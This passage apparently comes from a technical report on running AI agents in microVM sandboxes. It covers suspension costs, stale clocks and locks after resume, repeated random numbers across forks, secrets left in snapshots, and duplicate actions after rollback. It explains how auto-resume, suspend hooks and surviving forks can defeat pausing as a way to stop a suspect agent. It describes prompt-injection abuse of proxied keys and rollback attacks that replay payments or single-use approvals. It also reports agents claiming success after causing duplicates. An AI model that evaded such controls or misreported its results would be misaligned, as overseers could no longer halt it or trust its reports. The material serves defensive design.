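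Automatic pausing can also interrupt work. According to AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs*, a microVM counts as idle when no requests reach its network address for a set time. If the debugging agent runs inside the machine and starts a long test in the background, AWS could suspend the machine before the test finishes. AWS advises turning off automatic suspension for such programs or allowing a longer idle time. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a more careful system, which checks after each action whether it can safely unload the sandbox and keeps it loaded if the check fails.

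### What an idle machine costs

AWS charges about $0.000035 per second for a running microVM with 2 GB of memory and one virtual processor. Suspending it costs $0.0038 per GB to save the state, $0.00155 per GB to load it again, and $0.08 per GB per month for storage. With 2 GB of saved state, suspending and resuming once costs 2 × ($0.0038 + $0.00155) = $0.0107 before storage, as much as running the microVM for about 305 seconds. Suspending therefore saves money only if the pause lasts longer than about five minutes.

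| Idle time | Left running | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 5 minutes | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 1 hour | 12.6 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 7 hours | 88.3 cents | 1.2 cents |

A larger machine has the same break-even point as long as its saved state grows in proportion. An operator who can't predict a wait could suspend the machine after five idle minutes. This costs at most about twice what they would pay if they knew the length of the wait in advance. In AWS's example, 100 developers use machines that are idle for 5.5 hours of each working day. The monthly bill is $1,241 if the machines are suspended while idle, and about $2,500 if they keep running.

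The time limits matter more than the prices for the debugging agent. An AWS microVM can last up to 8 hours, including time spent suspended, so it can't stay suspended until Monday. Suspended machines also count toward the customer's memory quota. Sreenivasa gives the default quota as 400 GB per region, enough for 200 machines of 2 GB.

For longer waits, AWS offers "durable functions", which store the results of completed steps instead of the machine's state. AWS's example is an insurance claim that waits seven days for a human reviewer. This suits a fixed procedure, but the debugging agent would lose its servers and browser.

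E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely for free and doesn't count them toward the limit on running sandboxes. Running its default sandbox costs about $0.109 per hour, or about $7 for 64 hours if the runtime limit allowed it. But by default E2B destroys a sandbox when its timeout expires, which happens after five minutes unless the operator sets another time. An operator who forgets to choose "pause" instead would lose the agent's machine on Friday evening.

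The savings may be small compared with the cost of the model. Sreenivasa calculated that running the machines costs a few per cent of the model bill, and argues that the number of machines a customer can hold at once is the tighter limit. In a simulation of 33-second conversations, customers held 28 times as many machines when each was left to a 15-minute idle timeout as when each was closed promptly.

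### What is out of date after a pause

After an agent's virtual machine resumes, the guest's clock may still show the time when it was paused until something corrects it. Secure connections can then fail because a certificate issued during the pause appears not to be valid yet. Many services also reject signed requests if the timestamp is more than a few minutes off. Firecracker supports a virtual device called VMClock that helps programs in the guest follow the real time and handle jumps in the clock.

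Correcting the clock after a resume can trigger many timers at once. A timer set for a particular date and time fires immediately if that time passed during the pause. If the agent scheduled a separate check for every hour of the weekend, dozens of checks could start together. A timer that counts elapsed time usually fires late, because its count stops during the pause. If it had four minutes left when the agent paused on Friday, it fires four minutes after the agent resumes on Monday.

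Connections to outside services may close during the pause, and a program waiting for a reply on one may wait indefinitely. Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* warns that suspended machines lose their temporary IP addresses. The debugging agent may therefore have a different address when it resumes on Monday, and the staging service may refuse it if it accepts only known addresses.

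Login tokens often expire within hours, and renewing one may require the person who logged in. Replacing a key in a file may not help, because a running program can keep using the old key from memory. Cloudflare keeps keys out of the sandbox and uses an outside proxy to add them to outgoing requests, so a resumed agent can use the current key without changes inside the machine.

Expired locks are more dangerous, because the agent may continue without an error. Suppose the debugging agent held a ten-minute lock on the staging database when the operator paused it. The lock expired, and another agent acquired it and started a migration. When the first agent resumes, its memory still lists the lock as held, so it may write to the same tables. Checking the lock before each write helps, but a pause can fall between the check and the write. A safer design gives each new lock holder a higher number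 and makes the database reject writes that carry an earlier holder's number. A lock without a time limit can instead block everyone else for the whole weekend.

The agent's copy of shared work is out of date too. If colleagues changed the code repository over the weekend, Git normally rejects the agent's upload until the agent has included their changes, although a forced upload can overwrite them. Many databases offer less protection, so if the agent read a customer record on Friday and writes the whole record back on Monday, it may erase a new address that someone entered on Sunday. The conversation also contains Friday's file contents and test results, which the model may treat as current.

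### The order of a careful resume

AWS lets developers supply a resume hook, a routine that runs inside the machine before it receives new requests. The hook can reconnect to other services, renew credentials and check the saved state, but it must finish within 60 seconds.

The hook doesn't stop programs that were already running. It runs inside the guest, so the guest's other processes can run at the same time, and a background script could act on old data before the repairs are complete. To prevent this, a developer can freeze the agent's processes before the pause and release them only at the end. A careful resume would then go in this order:

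1. Hold back new commands from the harness and keep the agent's processes frozen.
2. Correct the clock, because checks on certificates and tokens depend on it.
3. Cancel or reschedule timers that came due during the pause.
4. Obtain new credentials. If a service refuses, the agent may have lost its access for a reason.
5. Close the old connections and open new ones with the new credentials.
6. Acquire any expired locks again. If someone else now holds one, the agent has to wait or change its plan.
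7. Fetch the current code and data. Doing this after acquiring the locks prevents others from changing the locked data before the agent writes to it.
8. Add the current time, the length of the pause and any important changes to the conversation, then let the agent continue.

Approvals from before the pause may have lapsed, so they need a separate check. After a pause of a few minutes, the resume routine could skip most of its checks, as long as it measures the pause with a clock outside the sandbox.

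### Old software and forgotten machines

Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, argued in 2005 that saved virtual machines undermine the usual ways of keeping computers secure, which assume that a fix lasts once it is made. Restoring a machine to an earlier state can bring back a flaw that administrators had patched, an account they had disabled, or an encryption key they had retired. A machine that has been paused for a month has a similar problem, because it lacks every fix made in that month.

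Garfinkel and Rosenblum also argued that saved machines multiply faster than administrators can maintain them. Setting up a physical computer takes time and money, but creating a virtual one is as easy as copying a file. Machines that are rarely switched on miss patches and virus scans. An infected machine can appear briefly, infect others and disappear before anyone finds it. They relied on their own experience and on anecdotes, because there were no published studies of how organisations used virtual machines.

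Services that keep paused sandboxes indefinitely for free make this problem more likely. A team that leaves 100 behind each day has 3,000 after a month. Cortex aims to let users return to a session months later exactly as they left it, which would also bring back months-old software.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed keeping account information and firewall rules outside the virtual machine, where a rollback can't change them. Cloudflare's proxy does something similar for keys. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also proposed patching saved machines while they are offline, but this is harder when the save includes memory. If a faulty program was running when the machine was saved, it is still loaded in the saved memory, so replacing its file on disk doesn't remove it. Changing the disk but not the saved memory can also corrupt files.

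Rebuilding snapshots and deleting old ones avoids this difficulty. AWS builds each machine image from a list of installation instructions and lets the operator deactivate old versions. The age of the software then has a limit:

greatest age = time between rebuilds + longest life of a machine

With weekly rebuilds and AWS's 8-hour limit on a machine's lifespan, no machine runs software from a build more than seven days and eight hours old. But a rebuild helps only if it installs patched versions. If the build instructions pin a package to an old version with a flaw, every rebuild installs that version again.

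On E2B, an operator can choose how long a sandbox may stay paused and unused before it is deleted, from one hour to 100 years. This doesn't limit the sandbox's total age, because one that someone uses every week may never reach the deadline. To limit that, the operator would need a separate deadline that counts from the day the sandbox was created.

Deleting old machines also removes passwords and keys left in their saved memory, but it can destroy unfinished work. A sensible compromise is to keep the memory for a few days and store the code changes and conversation separately for longer. The debugging agent could then continue in a newly built sandbox, though it would have to restart its servers. Google Cloud discards a suspended machine's saved memory after 60 days.

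### Pausing as a way to stop an agent

The hypervisor pauses a virtual machine from outside by stopping its virtual processors, so the agent inside can't refuse. The pause also preserves the machine's memory, so the operator can inspect it and later resume the agent. If the alarm was false, the agent loses some time but keeps its work. An operator can therefore pause an agent on weaker suspicion than would justify destroying its sandbox.

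Convenience features can weaken such a stop. AWS calls a suspend hook inside the machine before suspending it, which could warn hostile code and give it time to act. If automatic resume is on, the next request resumes the machine, and Huang and colleagues describe the same behavior on DeepSeek's platform. This is useful in training, but in an emergency a harness that is still running could resume the agent by sending its next command. AWS also deletes a suspended machine when its time limit expires, which would destroy the evidence. Before relying on a pause, the operator should turn off automatic resume and check how long the service will keep the machine.

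A harness that runs outside the sandbox keeps running when the sandbox is paused. A harness like the one in Anthropic's hosted service might treat the pause as a container failure and let the agent continue in a new container, so the operator has to stop the harness as well.

Jobs that the agent has started on other computers keep running while it is paused. If the agent has begun a deployment or rented a cloud machine, the operator has to find it in the log and cancel it separately. Revoking the agent's keys blocks new requests but may not cancel work that a service has already accepted. Pausing can increase the damage if the agent was watching a job and would have stopped it when an error appeared.

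If an operator pauses one of eight forks of an agent, the other seven keep running, possibly with the same harmful instructions. The operator has to trace the others, as they would after an intrusion, and pause them too. Pausing a whole group is feasible, since DeepSeek already does it when a training job loses its GPUs. But it doesn't remove what the agents have left on shared services, such as the posts on the ExploitGym agents' message board.

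## What happens when two copies share the same secrets and random numbers?

Forks of one agent start with the same passwords and keys in memory and with their random number generators in the same state. As a result, values that should be unique can appear in more than one fork, and a secret leaked from one fork can be used to attack the others. An ordinary pause and resume doesn't cause these problems, because only one copy ever runs. A rollback, however, can repeat values, because the restored machine may draw random numbers it already used before the rollback.

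### Why forks draw the same numbers

An operating system collects randomness from events that are hard to predict, such as the exact arrival times of network packets, and mixes it into a small block of memory called the random number generator's state. To produce a random number, the generator applies a fixed calculation to the state, then updates the state with another. Someone who sees only the numbers can't work out the state. But two machines with the same state produce the same numbers until at least one mixes in an event that the other didn't have.

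Many programs also have their own random number generator, which takes a starting value (a seed) from the operating system once and then runs independently, which is faster. A sandbox can therefore contain dozens of generators, and a fork copies the state of each one that is running.

Repeated random numbers can waste work even when nobody is attacking. If a test program that picks its inputs at random is forked into eight copies while running, all eight may test the same inputs.

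Evaluators sometimes want random numbers to repeat, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did when they replayed simulated tool failures. They can get this without repeating keys by giving the simulation a separate random number generator and leaving the one that creates keys unchanged.

### How a repeated number reveals a private key

A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key signed a message. In DSA, an older signature standard, the signer has a private key *x* and draws a new random number *k* for every signature. The numbers *p*, *q* and *g* are public. For a message with the hash *H*, the signature consists of two numbers:

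*r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*H* + *x* × *r*) mod *q*

Here "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *q*.

Suppose two forks sign different messages, with hashes *H*₁ and *H*₂, and draw the same *k*. Both signatures then contain the same *r*, which shows an observer that *k* was repeated. Subtracting one *s* from the other removes the private key from the equation:

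*s*₁ − *s*₂ = *k*⁻¹ × (*H*₁ − *H*₂) mod *q*

The observer can solve this for *k* and then use either signature to find *x*:

*k* = (*H*₁ − *H*₂) × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *q*

*x* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *H*₁) × *r*⁻¹ mod *q*

An example with small numbers shows that this works. Let *p* = 23, *q* = 11, *g* = 2, *x* = 7 and *k* = 3, so *r* = 8. Hashes of 5 and 9 give *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 7. Working mod 11, the observer calculates 5 − 9 = −4 ≡ 7 and 2 − 7 = −5 ≡ 6. The inverse of 6 is 2, so *k* ≡ 7 × 2 = 14 ≡ 3. The observer then recovers the private key, *x* ≡ (2 × 3 − 5) × 8⁻¹ ≡ 1 × 7 = 7.

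A real *q* has at least 160 bits, but the attack takes the same few steps. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, has the same weakness. Ed25519, a newer method common for SSH keys, calculates its one-time number from the key and the message, so forks that sign different messages don't repeat the number.

### Attacks on restored machines

Ristenpart and Yilek first showed this kind of failure in real software in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010). They opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. In the type of connection they tested, the browser picks a secret, encrypts it and sends it to the server, and both sides derive the session's keys from that secret. Firefox sent the same secret to both servers in every trial, so the operator of one site could have decrypted a recording of the user's session with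 the other site.

In 2010, Firefox mixed in new randomness only after 100 mouse events. A person soon produces that many, but an agent that controls a browser through commands might not. Chrome on Linux of that time failed in the same way if it had opened a secure page before the snapshot. The current version of the TLS protocol no longer lets the browser choose the secret alone.

Ristenpart and Yilek also attacked an Apache web server that used a DSA key. Before each connection, Apache added the time, its process number and part of its working memory to its random number generator, but all three could be the same after each restore. They restored the machine five times, and each time a script tried to connect every tenth of a second until the server answered. Under VirtualBox, all five runs signed with the same random number *k*, which is enough to extract the server's private key.

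The machine was set to synchronise its clock, but it accepted connections before doing so. Timing varied more on VMware. With clock synchronisation on, *k* repeated in three of ten pairs when the host had rebooted before each restore, and in none when it hadn't.

A remedy called hedging derives *k* from the random number, the message and the signing key together. Two forks with the same random number then get a different *k* for different messages. Hedging made DSA signing 3 to 8% slower and had no noticeable effect on the time to open a connection. It does little for key generation, which usually has no other input to mix in.

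An application could also ask the operating system for new random numbers just before it needs them. Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, tested in 2014 whether this would be enough. It wasn't, because Linux's own generator repeated its output after a restore. Linux kept new randomness in one store, or pool, and produced numbers from another, and they found three situations in which nothing new reached the second pool in time:

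- The output pool still had up to 56 bits that Linux counted as unused, so it served small requests from those.
- New events waited in a buffer for up to a second or until 64 of them had arrived, and a program could ask for a number before then.
- Linux estimated that the input pool held less than 192 bits of randomness, so it passed nothing on.

The last of these was the most serious. Every snapshot taken in this condition repeated its output for the full 30 seconds of the test. When another program kept draining the input pool, the repeats lasted throughout a 120-second test. Just logging in to prepare the machine for a snapshot typically used up enough randomness to cause the problem.

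Everspaugh and colleagues then restored 27 snapshots twice each and created an RSA key after every restore. One snapshot produced two keys that shared a prime number. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, so anyone with two public keys that share a prime can find it by calculating the keys' greatest common divisor. The other keys differed mostly because Linux had loaded the key program at different memory addresses. With this address randomisation turned off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical private keys.

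The tests didn't use the random number instruction that many processors have, and Linux's developers have since rewritten its random number generator. Brooker says that software generators repeat the same numbers in each clone unless someone takes action, but that clones relying on the processor's instruction don't have this problem.

### Telling a machine that it is a copy

Nothing in a restored machine's memory shows that it is a copy, so the hypervisor has to provide that information. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit number, the VM generation identifier, which the hypervisor places in memory that the guest can read. The number changes when someone restores, clones or recovers the machine from a backup, but not during a reboot, a live migration or an ordinary pause.

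The hypervisor gives each fork a different number and notifies the guest's kernel, which mixes that number into its random number generator. The forks' generators then diverge even if the forks start at the same instant. Linux gained this feature in 2022.

*#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), a set of slides by AWS engineers, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because a program can still ask for a random number before the kernel has handled the notification. Keeping the agent's processes frozen until the kernel has updated its generator would prevent them from doing this.

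Updating the kernel's generator also doesn't change the generators inside applications. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, pointed out that those still repeat after a clone, as do identifiers that programs created earlier. *OneBarrier* (2026) shows why no single fix reaches them all. Its system does the opposite by making a server draw the same numbers again after a crash, and it had to control each source of randomness separately. The OpenSSL encryption library calls the kernel directly, while the Redis database reads a special file. The JavaScript engine in Node.js bypasses the kernel and takes the seed for its `Math.random` function from the processor.

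*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) deals with three problems: application-level random number generators that stay out of date, values that a program creates before a copy and uses after it, and secrets that move from memory to storage. It compares three remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WIPEONSUSPEND | The kernel erases marked memory before the machine stops, so a program finds its generator empty and has to seed it again | The kernel has to know in advance that the machine will stop |
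| VmGenId | The hypervisor supplies a new identifier and the kernel updates its generator | Generators in applications may not notice |
| SysGenId | The kernel gives programs a number that changes with every restore, which they can check before each use | Every program has to be written to check it |

Values created before the copy are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a program in the debugging agent's sandbox picks a random order number, and the operator forks the sandbox before the program sends the order. Both forks will send the same number, even if their random number generators now produce different values. Checking for a fork just before sending doesn't rule this out, because a fork can happen between the check and the send, just as a program can lose a lock between checking it and writing.

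Since version 6.8, Linux has sent programs an event when the generation identifier changes. The event doesn't include the identifier, because the kernel uses it as a source of randomness. *ptp* (Itazuri, 2026), a set of changes since merged into Linux, added a similar signal to the VMClock device. One VMClock counter goes up after both live migrations and snapshot restores, and a new one goes up only after restores. A program can therefore tell whether it only needs to correct its clock or also has to replace its identifiers, reopen its connections and reseed its random number generator. Firecracker has supported this since version 1.15, released in March 2026, but only programs that listen for the signal benefit.

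When a system forks a container or process, the host's kernel keeps running, and its random number generator gives each copy different numbers. But the copies' own generators still start from the same state, and the generation identifier doesn't change because the virtual machine hasn't been restored. OpenSSL detects an ordinary `fork` because the new process has a different process ID. CRIU gives a restored process its old ID, so this check can miss the copy.

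### What an operator can check

When AWS builds an image for its microVMs, everything that a program generates during the build, including identifiers and secrets, is the same in every machine that starts from that image. AWS tells developers to create such values after the start, or to replace them in a routine that runs when a new machine starts. It lists the standard security libraries of Node.js, Java 11 or later, Python 3.12 or later, and .NET 8 or later as safe, because they get their randomness from the kernel. Programs that use OpenSSL need a version that AWS has modified for snapshots, and developers who use their own base image have to install that version themselves.

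The same question arises on E2B and any other service that can start several sandboxes from one memory snapshot. To test a service, an operator can run a small program that draws one random number from each library the agent uses, then take a snapshot while the program waits. The operator then starts two forks, lets the program draw again in both, and compares the results. Matching numbers reveal a fault, but different numbers don't rule one out, because small differences in timing can hide a problem that shows up in another run.

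Linux saves a random seed in a file for its next boot, so each copy of a virtual machine could use the same seed when it reboots. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, guidance from before Firecracker supported the generation identifier, recommends deleting that file.

### One memory layout for every fork

Many attacks on software work only if the attacker knows where certain code is in memory. Address space layout randomisation, which *Oreo* (2024) describes as a widely used defence, makes those locations hard to guess by placing code and data at random addresses. Forking weakens this protection because the kernel and every running program keep the addresses they had in the snapshot. An attacker who learns the layout of one fork therefore knows it for all the others.

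Suppose an attacker must guess which of 65,536 possible positions is correct and gets one guess on each of 1,000 machines. If the machines started separately, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 1.5%, and a success doesn't reveal the position on any other. If they are forks of one snapshot, they all share the same position, so the attacker can try a different one on each machine. The chance of finding it is again about 1.5%, but it then works on all 1,000.

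*Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) describes work on a similar weakness in OSv, a small operating system that runs a single program. OSv used nearly the same memory addresses every time it started, which made attacks easier to repeat. Wollman and Hastings changed it to choose random addresses when it loads the program and creates threads. This wouldn't change the addresses of a program already running in a snapshot.

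For snapshots, Ustiugov and colleagues suggest either randomising the memory layout again during the restore or regularly making new snapshots. The second is simpler and limits how many machines share a layout. Restarting an exposed server after the fork also gives it new memory addresses, but loses some of the time the snapshot saved.

### Shared identities and sessions

Linux creates a random identifier at every boot, and all forks of a machine share it. A monitoring system that uses this identifier to tell machines apart would combine the records of eight forks, and an investigator might not be able to find out which fork deleted a database. The harness should give each fork a new name from outside the machine and record it with every command.

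Forking also duplicates login sessions. Huang and colleagues include credentials and browser state in the workspaces that TClone forks, so that each copy can continue where the original left off. Eight forked browsers may look like one user to a website. If one fork logs out or changes the account's settings, the other seven may lose access or see changes they didn't make. Every fork also has the same one-time tokens, and a rollback can restore a token the agent has already used.

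Encrypted connections are more delicate. Modern encryption often works by combining each message with a stream of bits that both ends derive from a shared key and a message counter. Two forks have the same key and the same counter, so their next messages on a copied connection use the same stream. If *A* and *B* are the messages, *K* the stream and ⊕ the operation that combines them bit by bit, then

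(*A* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*B* ⊕ *K*) = *A* ⊕ *B*

An eavesdropper who records both encrypted messages can remove the keystream without knowing the key. If they can guess one message, they can read the other. TClone avoids this by closing outside connections at every fork. With other systems, the operator should make sure these connections close before either copy sends anything.

### Passwords in snapshot files

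A password that a program keeps only in memory normally disappears when the machine shuts down. A memory snapshot writes it to a file, along with decryption keys and login cookies. The file sometimes also contains passwords from programs that have already exited, because the system doesn't always erase memory when a program frees it. The service may then copy the file to remote storage and keep it for months. Deleting the password from the running machine doesn't remove it from earlier snapshots.

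A stolen snapshot contains the state of every random number generator in the machine. Until a restored machine adds fresh randomness to these generators, the thief can calculate the numbers they will produce and any new keys made from them.

Operators should therefore protect a memory snapshot as carefully as the most sensitive password the machine has ever held. They can encrypt it, restrict who may restore or download it, and delete it after a fixed time. Taking reusable snapshots before anyone logs in is safer still. The debugging agent's snapshot is harder to make safe, because the login to the staging service is part of the state worth saving. A separate test account that can reach only that service would limit the damage.

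### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

A key that never enters the sandbox can't end up in its snapshots or forks. In Cloudflare's design, a developer writes a short function for each outside service the agent may use. The agent sends its request without a key. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts it, looks up the function for that address, adds the key to the request's headers and forwards it. Unikraft's *Release 11* (2026) introduced a similar "network shield" alongside snapshot branching. The shield runs in a separate microVM between the sandbox and the internet and can also filter traffic.

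This makes forks much easier to manage, because every fork uses the current key, as does a resumed agent. If the proxy can tell the forks apart, it can also give them different rights. For example, it could let seven forks only read from the staging database and allow the eighth to write to it.

The agent can still use a key it can't read. If an attacker takes over the agent through a prompt injection, the proxy will add the key to the attacker's requests too, unless the proxy's rules forbid them. A rule that only checks the address offers little protection, because reading a file and deleting a repository may use the same address. The proxy should also check the type of request and the resource it affects, which takes more work to set up for each service.

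A service's response can also contain secrets. When the debugging agent logs in to the staging service, the service returns a login cookie and the browser stores it in memory, so the next snapshot contains it. The proxy could keep the real cookie and give the browser a substitute, but someone would have to build that for each service.

To add a key to an encrypted web request, the proxy has to decrypt the request first. Programs in the sandbox therefore have to trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it. The proxy can also read everything the agent sends through it and holds the keys for many sandboxes, so it is a valuable target for attackers.

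Some keys aren't sent in requests. A key that signs software releases, for example, has to be wherever the signing happens. The operator can move the signing to a service outside the sandbox, which receives the message and returns only the signature. That service also generates the one-time number *k*, so forking the agent can't make *k* repeat, as long as the signing service doesn't itself run from a snapshot.

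## What happens to actions outside the sandbox after a rollback?

Suppose the debugging agent buys a $500 software licence at 10:20, and at 10:30 the operator restores a snapshot from 10:00. The restored machine has no record of the purchase, but the seller still has the money. If the agent reaches the same step again, it may buy a second licence.

### The output commit problem

Designers of distributed systems faced this problem long before AI agents, when they worked on restarting crashed programs from checkpoints. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that if a program rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too. Otherwise, the receiver has a message that the sender, in its restored state, never sent. The outside world can't roll back. A printer can't erase a character it has printed,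 and a cash machine can't retrieve the notes a customer has taken.

Before a system sends any output, it has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem. The system can save a checkpoint before sending, or it can keep a log for deterministic replay, which brings a restarted program back to the same state.

Both solutions are meant for crashes, after which the system should return to its latest state. An agent that rolls back because its work was wrong deliberately returns to a state from before the output was sent, so a checkpoint taken at the time of sending does not help.

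### Holding, undoing and recognising requests

A system can hold its output until a rollback is no longer possible. *Remus*, by Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, describes a system that keeps a copy of a virtual machine on a second host and updates it up to 40 times a second. The system holds every outgoing network packet until the second host has the state that produced it. If the first host fails, the held packets are lost and the machine continues from the copy. Its output may then differ, but this does no harm because nobody received the first version. The packets wait only tens of milliseconds. To protect an agent that may roll back half an hour later, Remus would have to hold the agent's packets for half an hour, and the agent would get no replies in the meantime.

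A transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect, but every service involved has to support transactions. *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009) notes that actions in the real world usually come after the transaction has committed, because a failed transaction wouldn't undo them. If such an action turns out to be wrong, a compensating action can sometimes repair it. A seller might refund a licence, perhaps for a fee, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

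An idempotency key is a unique identifier that a client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. The server stores the key with the result. If the same request arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the action, such as charging a customer. The payment company Stripe also rejects a known key that arrives with different request details. This protection works only if the client sends the same key again, which an ordinary program can easily do because it keeps the original request and resends it.

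### Why checking before a retry is not enough

An agent could instead check whether its payment went through before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and simulated services with different failures. These agents were not rolled back, so they remembered their first attempt. When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, the stronger models nearly always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, their check found no record of it, and they tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

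Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Suppose a payment request times out. The request may be lost or only delayed, and until it arrives, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend it within some time *T*. It will then also resend a request that is only delayed, and if the delay is longer than *T* plus the time a new payment takes to become visible, the customer pays twice.

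Waiting before the check works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, the action happened exactly once in only 84% of runs, even with an hour's wait. Request identifiers worked better. The table shows how often four models caused a duplicate action when few services accepted identifiers and when all did.

| Failure | Few services accept identifiers | All accept identifiers |
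|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server reports an error although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Only half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Most of the remaining duplicates came from how the agents used the identifiers. When agents retried while the original request was still on its way, they reused its identifier in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had no identifier, and 68% of these caused a duplicate. In two retries, the agent made up a new identifier, and both caused duplicates. Users would rarely have noticed, because the agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

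### Payments that repeat after a restore

A restored agent is worse off than Li's agents because it may have no record of its first attempt. If it chose the identifier after the checkpoint, the restore has removed that too. The model then writes the request again, usually with different wording and a new identifier.

Zheng and colleagues showed in March 2026 how an attacker could exploit this. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework (the software that runs the agent) automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the $500 again under a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. Bob can repeat the attack,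 and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues tested this attack, which they call Action Replay, by running Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 restored runs paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did. With only 10 restored runs, the true rate could be as low as about 70%, but a high rate is to be expected when the agent picks a new random reference number after every restore. If the harness had chosen the number before the checkpoint and made the agent use it, the bank would have rejected the second payment.

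### Single-use approvals that come back

In the second attack, Authority Resurrection, an employee abuses rollback. The employee asks the agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager issues a single-use approval token for the deletion. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the moment when it had just received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data.

Whether a used token works again after a rollback depends on the server. If the server checks only the token's digital signature, the token still passes, and both attempts in the test succeeded. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Such a list is therefore a simple defence, as long as nobody rolls it back. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, reported that a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault's own database.

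Zheng and colleagues also collected bug reports and warnings for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. They found at least 45 problems with repeated or leftover effects, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The reports show that duplicates are common, but not how often a restore causes them, because some concern ordinary retries or tools that ran twice after a user approved them.

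### What changes with a whole machine

These tests restored only the agent's conversation. A full snapshot of a machine with the harness inside should cause the same problem, because restoring it removes the agent's record of the payment. The restore also brings back any approval tokens in files, running programs or the browser. If the harness runs outside the machine and keeps its conversation, the agent still has a record of the payment. But the receipt is gone from the disk, so the agent might conclude that the payment failed.

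Restoring a full snapshot can also repeat an action without any involvement from the model. Suppose a mail program in the sandbox had a message in its queue when the snapshot was taken and sent it a second later. After a restore, the program sends it again. This duplicate is easier to catch because the message is identical and usually carries the same identifier.

Restoring the whole machine can accidentally prevent a duplicate payment. If a program in the sandbox picks the payment's reference number at random, the restored random number generator may produce the same number again, and the bank would recognise the repeat. An operator shouldn't rely on this, because the measures that stop forks from sharing keys also make the generator produce new numbers after a restore.

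### Returning the recorded answer

Actions from before the checkpoint are easy to avoid repeating. AgentRewind (Zhuang et al.) rebuilds the conversation up to that point from a log without rerunning the commands, so it doesn't repeat their effects. Actions the agent took after the checkpoint are harder to handle because the agent may take them again.

Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy, ACRFence, that logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. It ignores differences in details such as reference numbers and timestamps, and looks for differences in the amount or recipient. The proxy then does one of three things:

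- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the proxy returns the recorded answer and sends nothing.
- If the request differs, the proxy blocks it, shows the earlier action and requires the agent to start a new branch explicitly.
- If the request reuses a spent approval, the proxy warns the agent before it tries.

The second rule exists because a restored agent may have a good reason to act differently. Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. They warn that the model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. If a user wants to send Bob $500 twice, the second payment might never be sent. A recorded answer can also be out of date, for instance if the seller has since cancelled the order. And if the crash happens before the bank replies, the log contains no answer to return.

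*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a simpler method that calculates the identifier from the request itself:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

If a restored agent writes exactly the same request in the same time period, the request gets the same identifier, but changing a single word gives it a different one. The time period is also hard to choose. With one-hour periods, a payment at 13:59 and its repeat at 14:01 look like two payments. Without a time period, next month's identical payment looks like a repeat.

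Li recommends that the harness keep one identifier for each intended action and replace any that the model makes up. For the licence, the harness could use the seller's invoice number, which stays the same however the model words the request. These identifiers must be stored outside the recovery boundary to survive a rollback. This method works well for payments and orders, but an email often has no such number.

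### Forks that all act

After a rollback, one agent tries again, whereas forking lets several agents act at once. If the operator forks the debugging agent just before it emails the customer, eight forks can send eight emails, and choosing one fork afterwards doesn't recall the other seven emails. DeltaBox makes larger accidents possible because it can start 64 forks of one process in under half a second.

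Request identifiers solve only part of this problem. If the agent chose an order number before the fork, all eight orders carry it and the shop accepts only the first. But that order may come from a fork that the search later discards, and it may be for the wrong product. If each fork chooses its own number, the shop accepts all eight orders.

An operator can limit what the forks do in several ways:

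| Option | What a fork can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files and programs in the sandbox | It can't download packages or use real services |
| Simulated services | Send test emails and place test orders | The real service may behave differently |
| Held output | Write real requests, which wait for approval | It can't use a reply that doesn't exist yet |
| Only the chosen fork may act | Prepare an action and carry it out if chosen | The search can't compare the real results |

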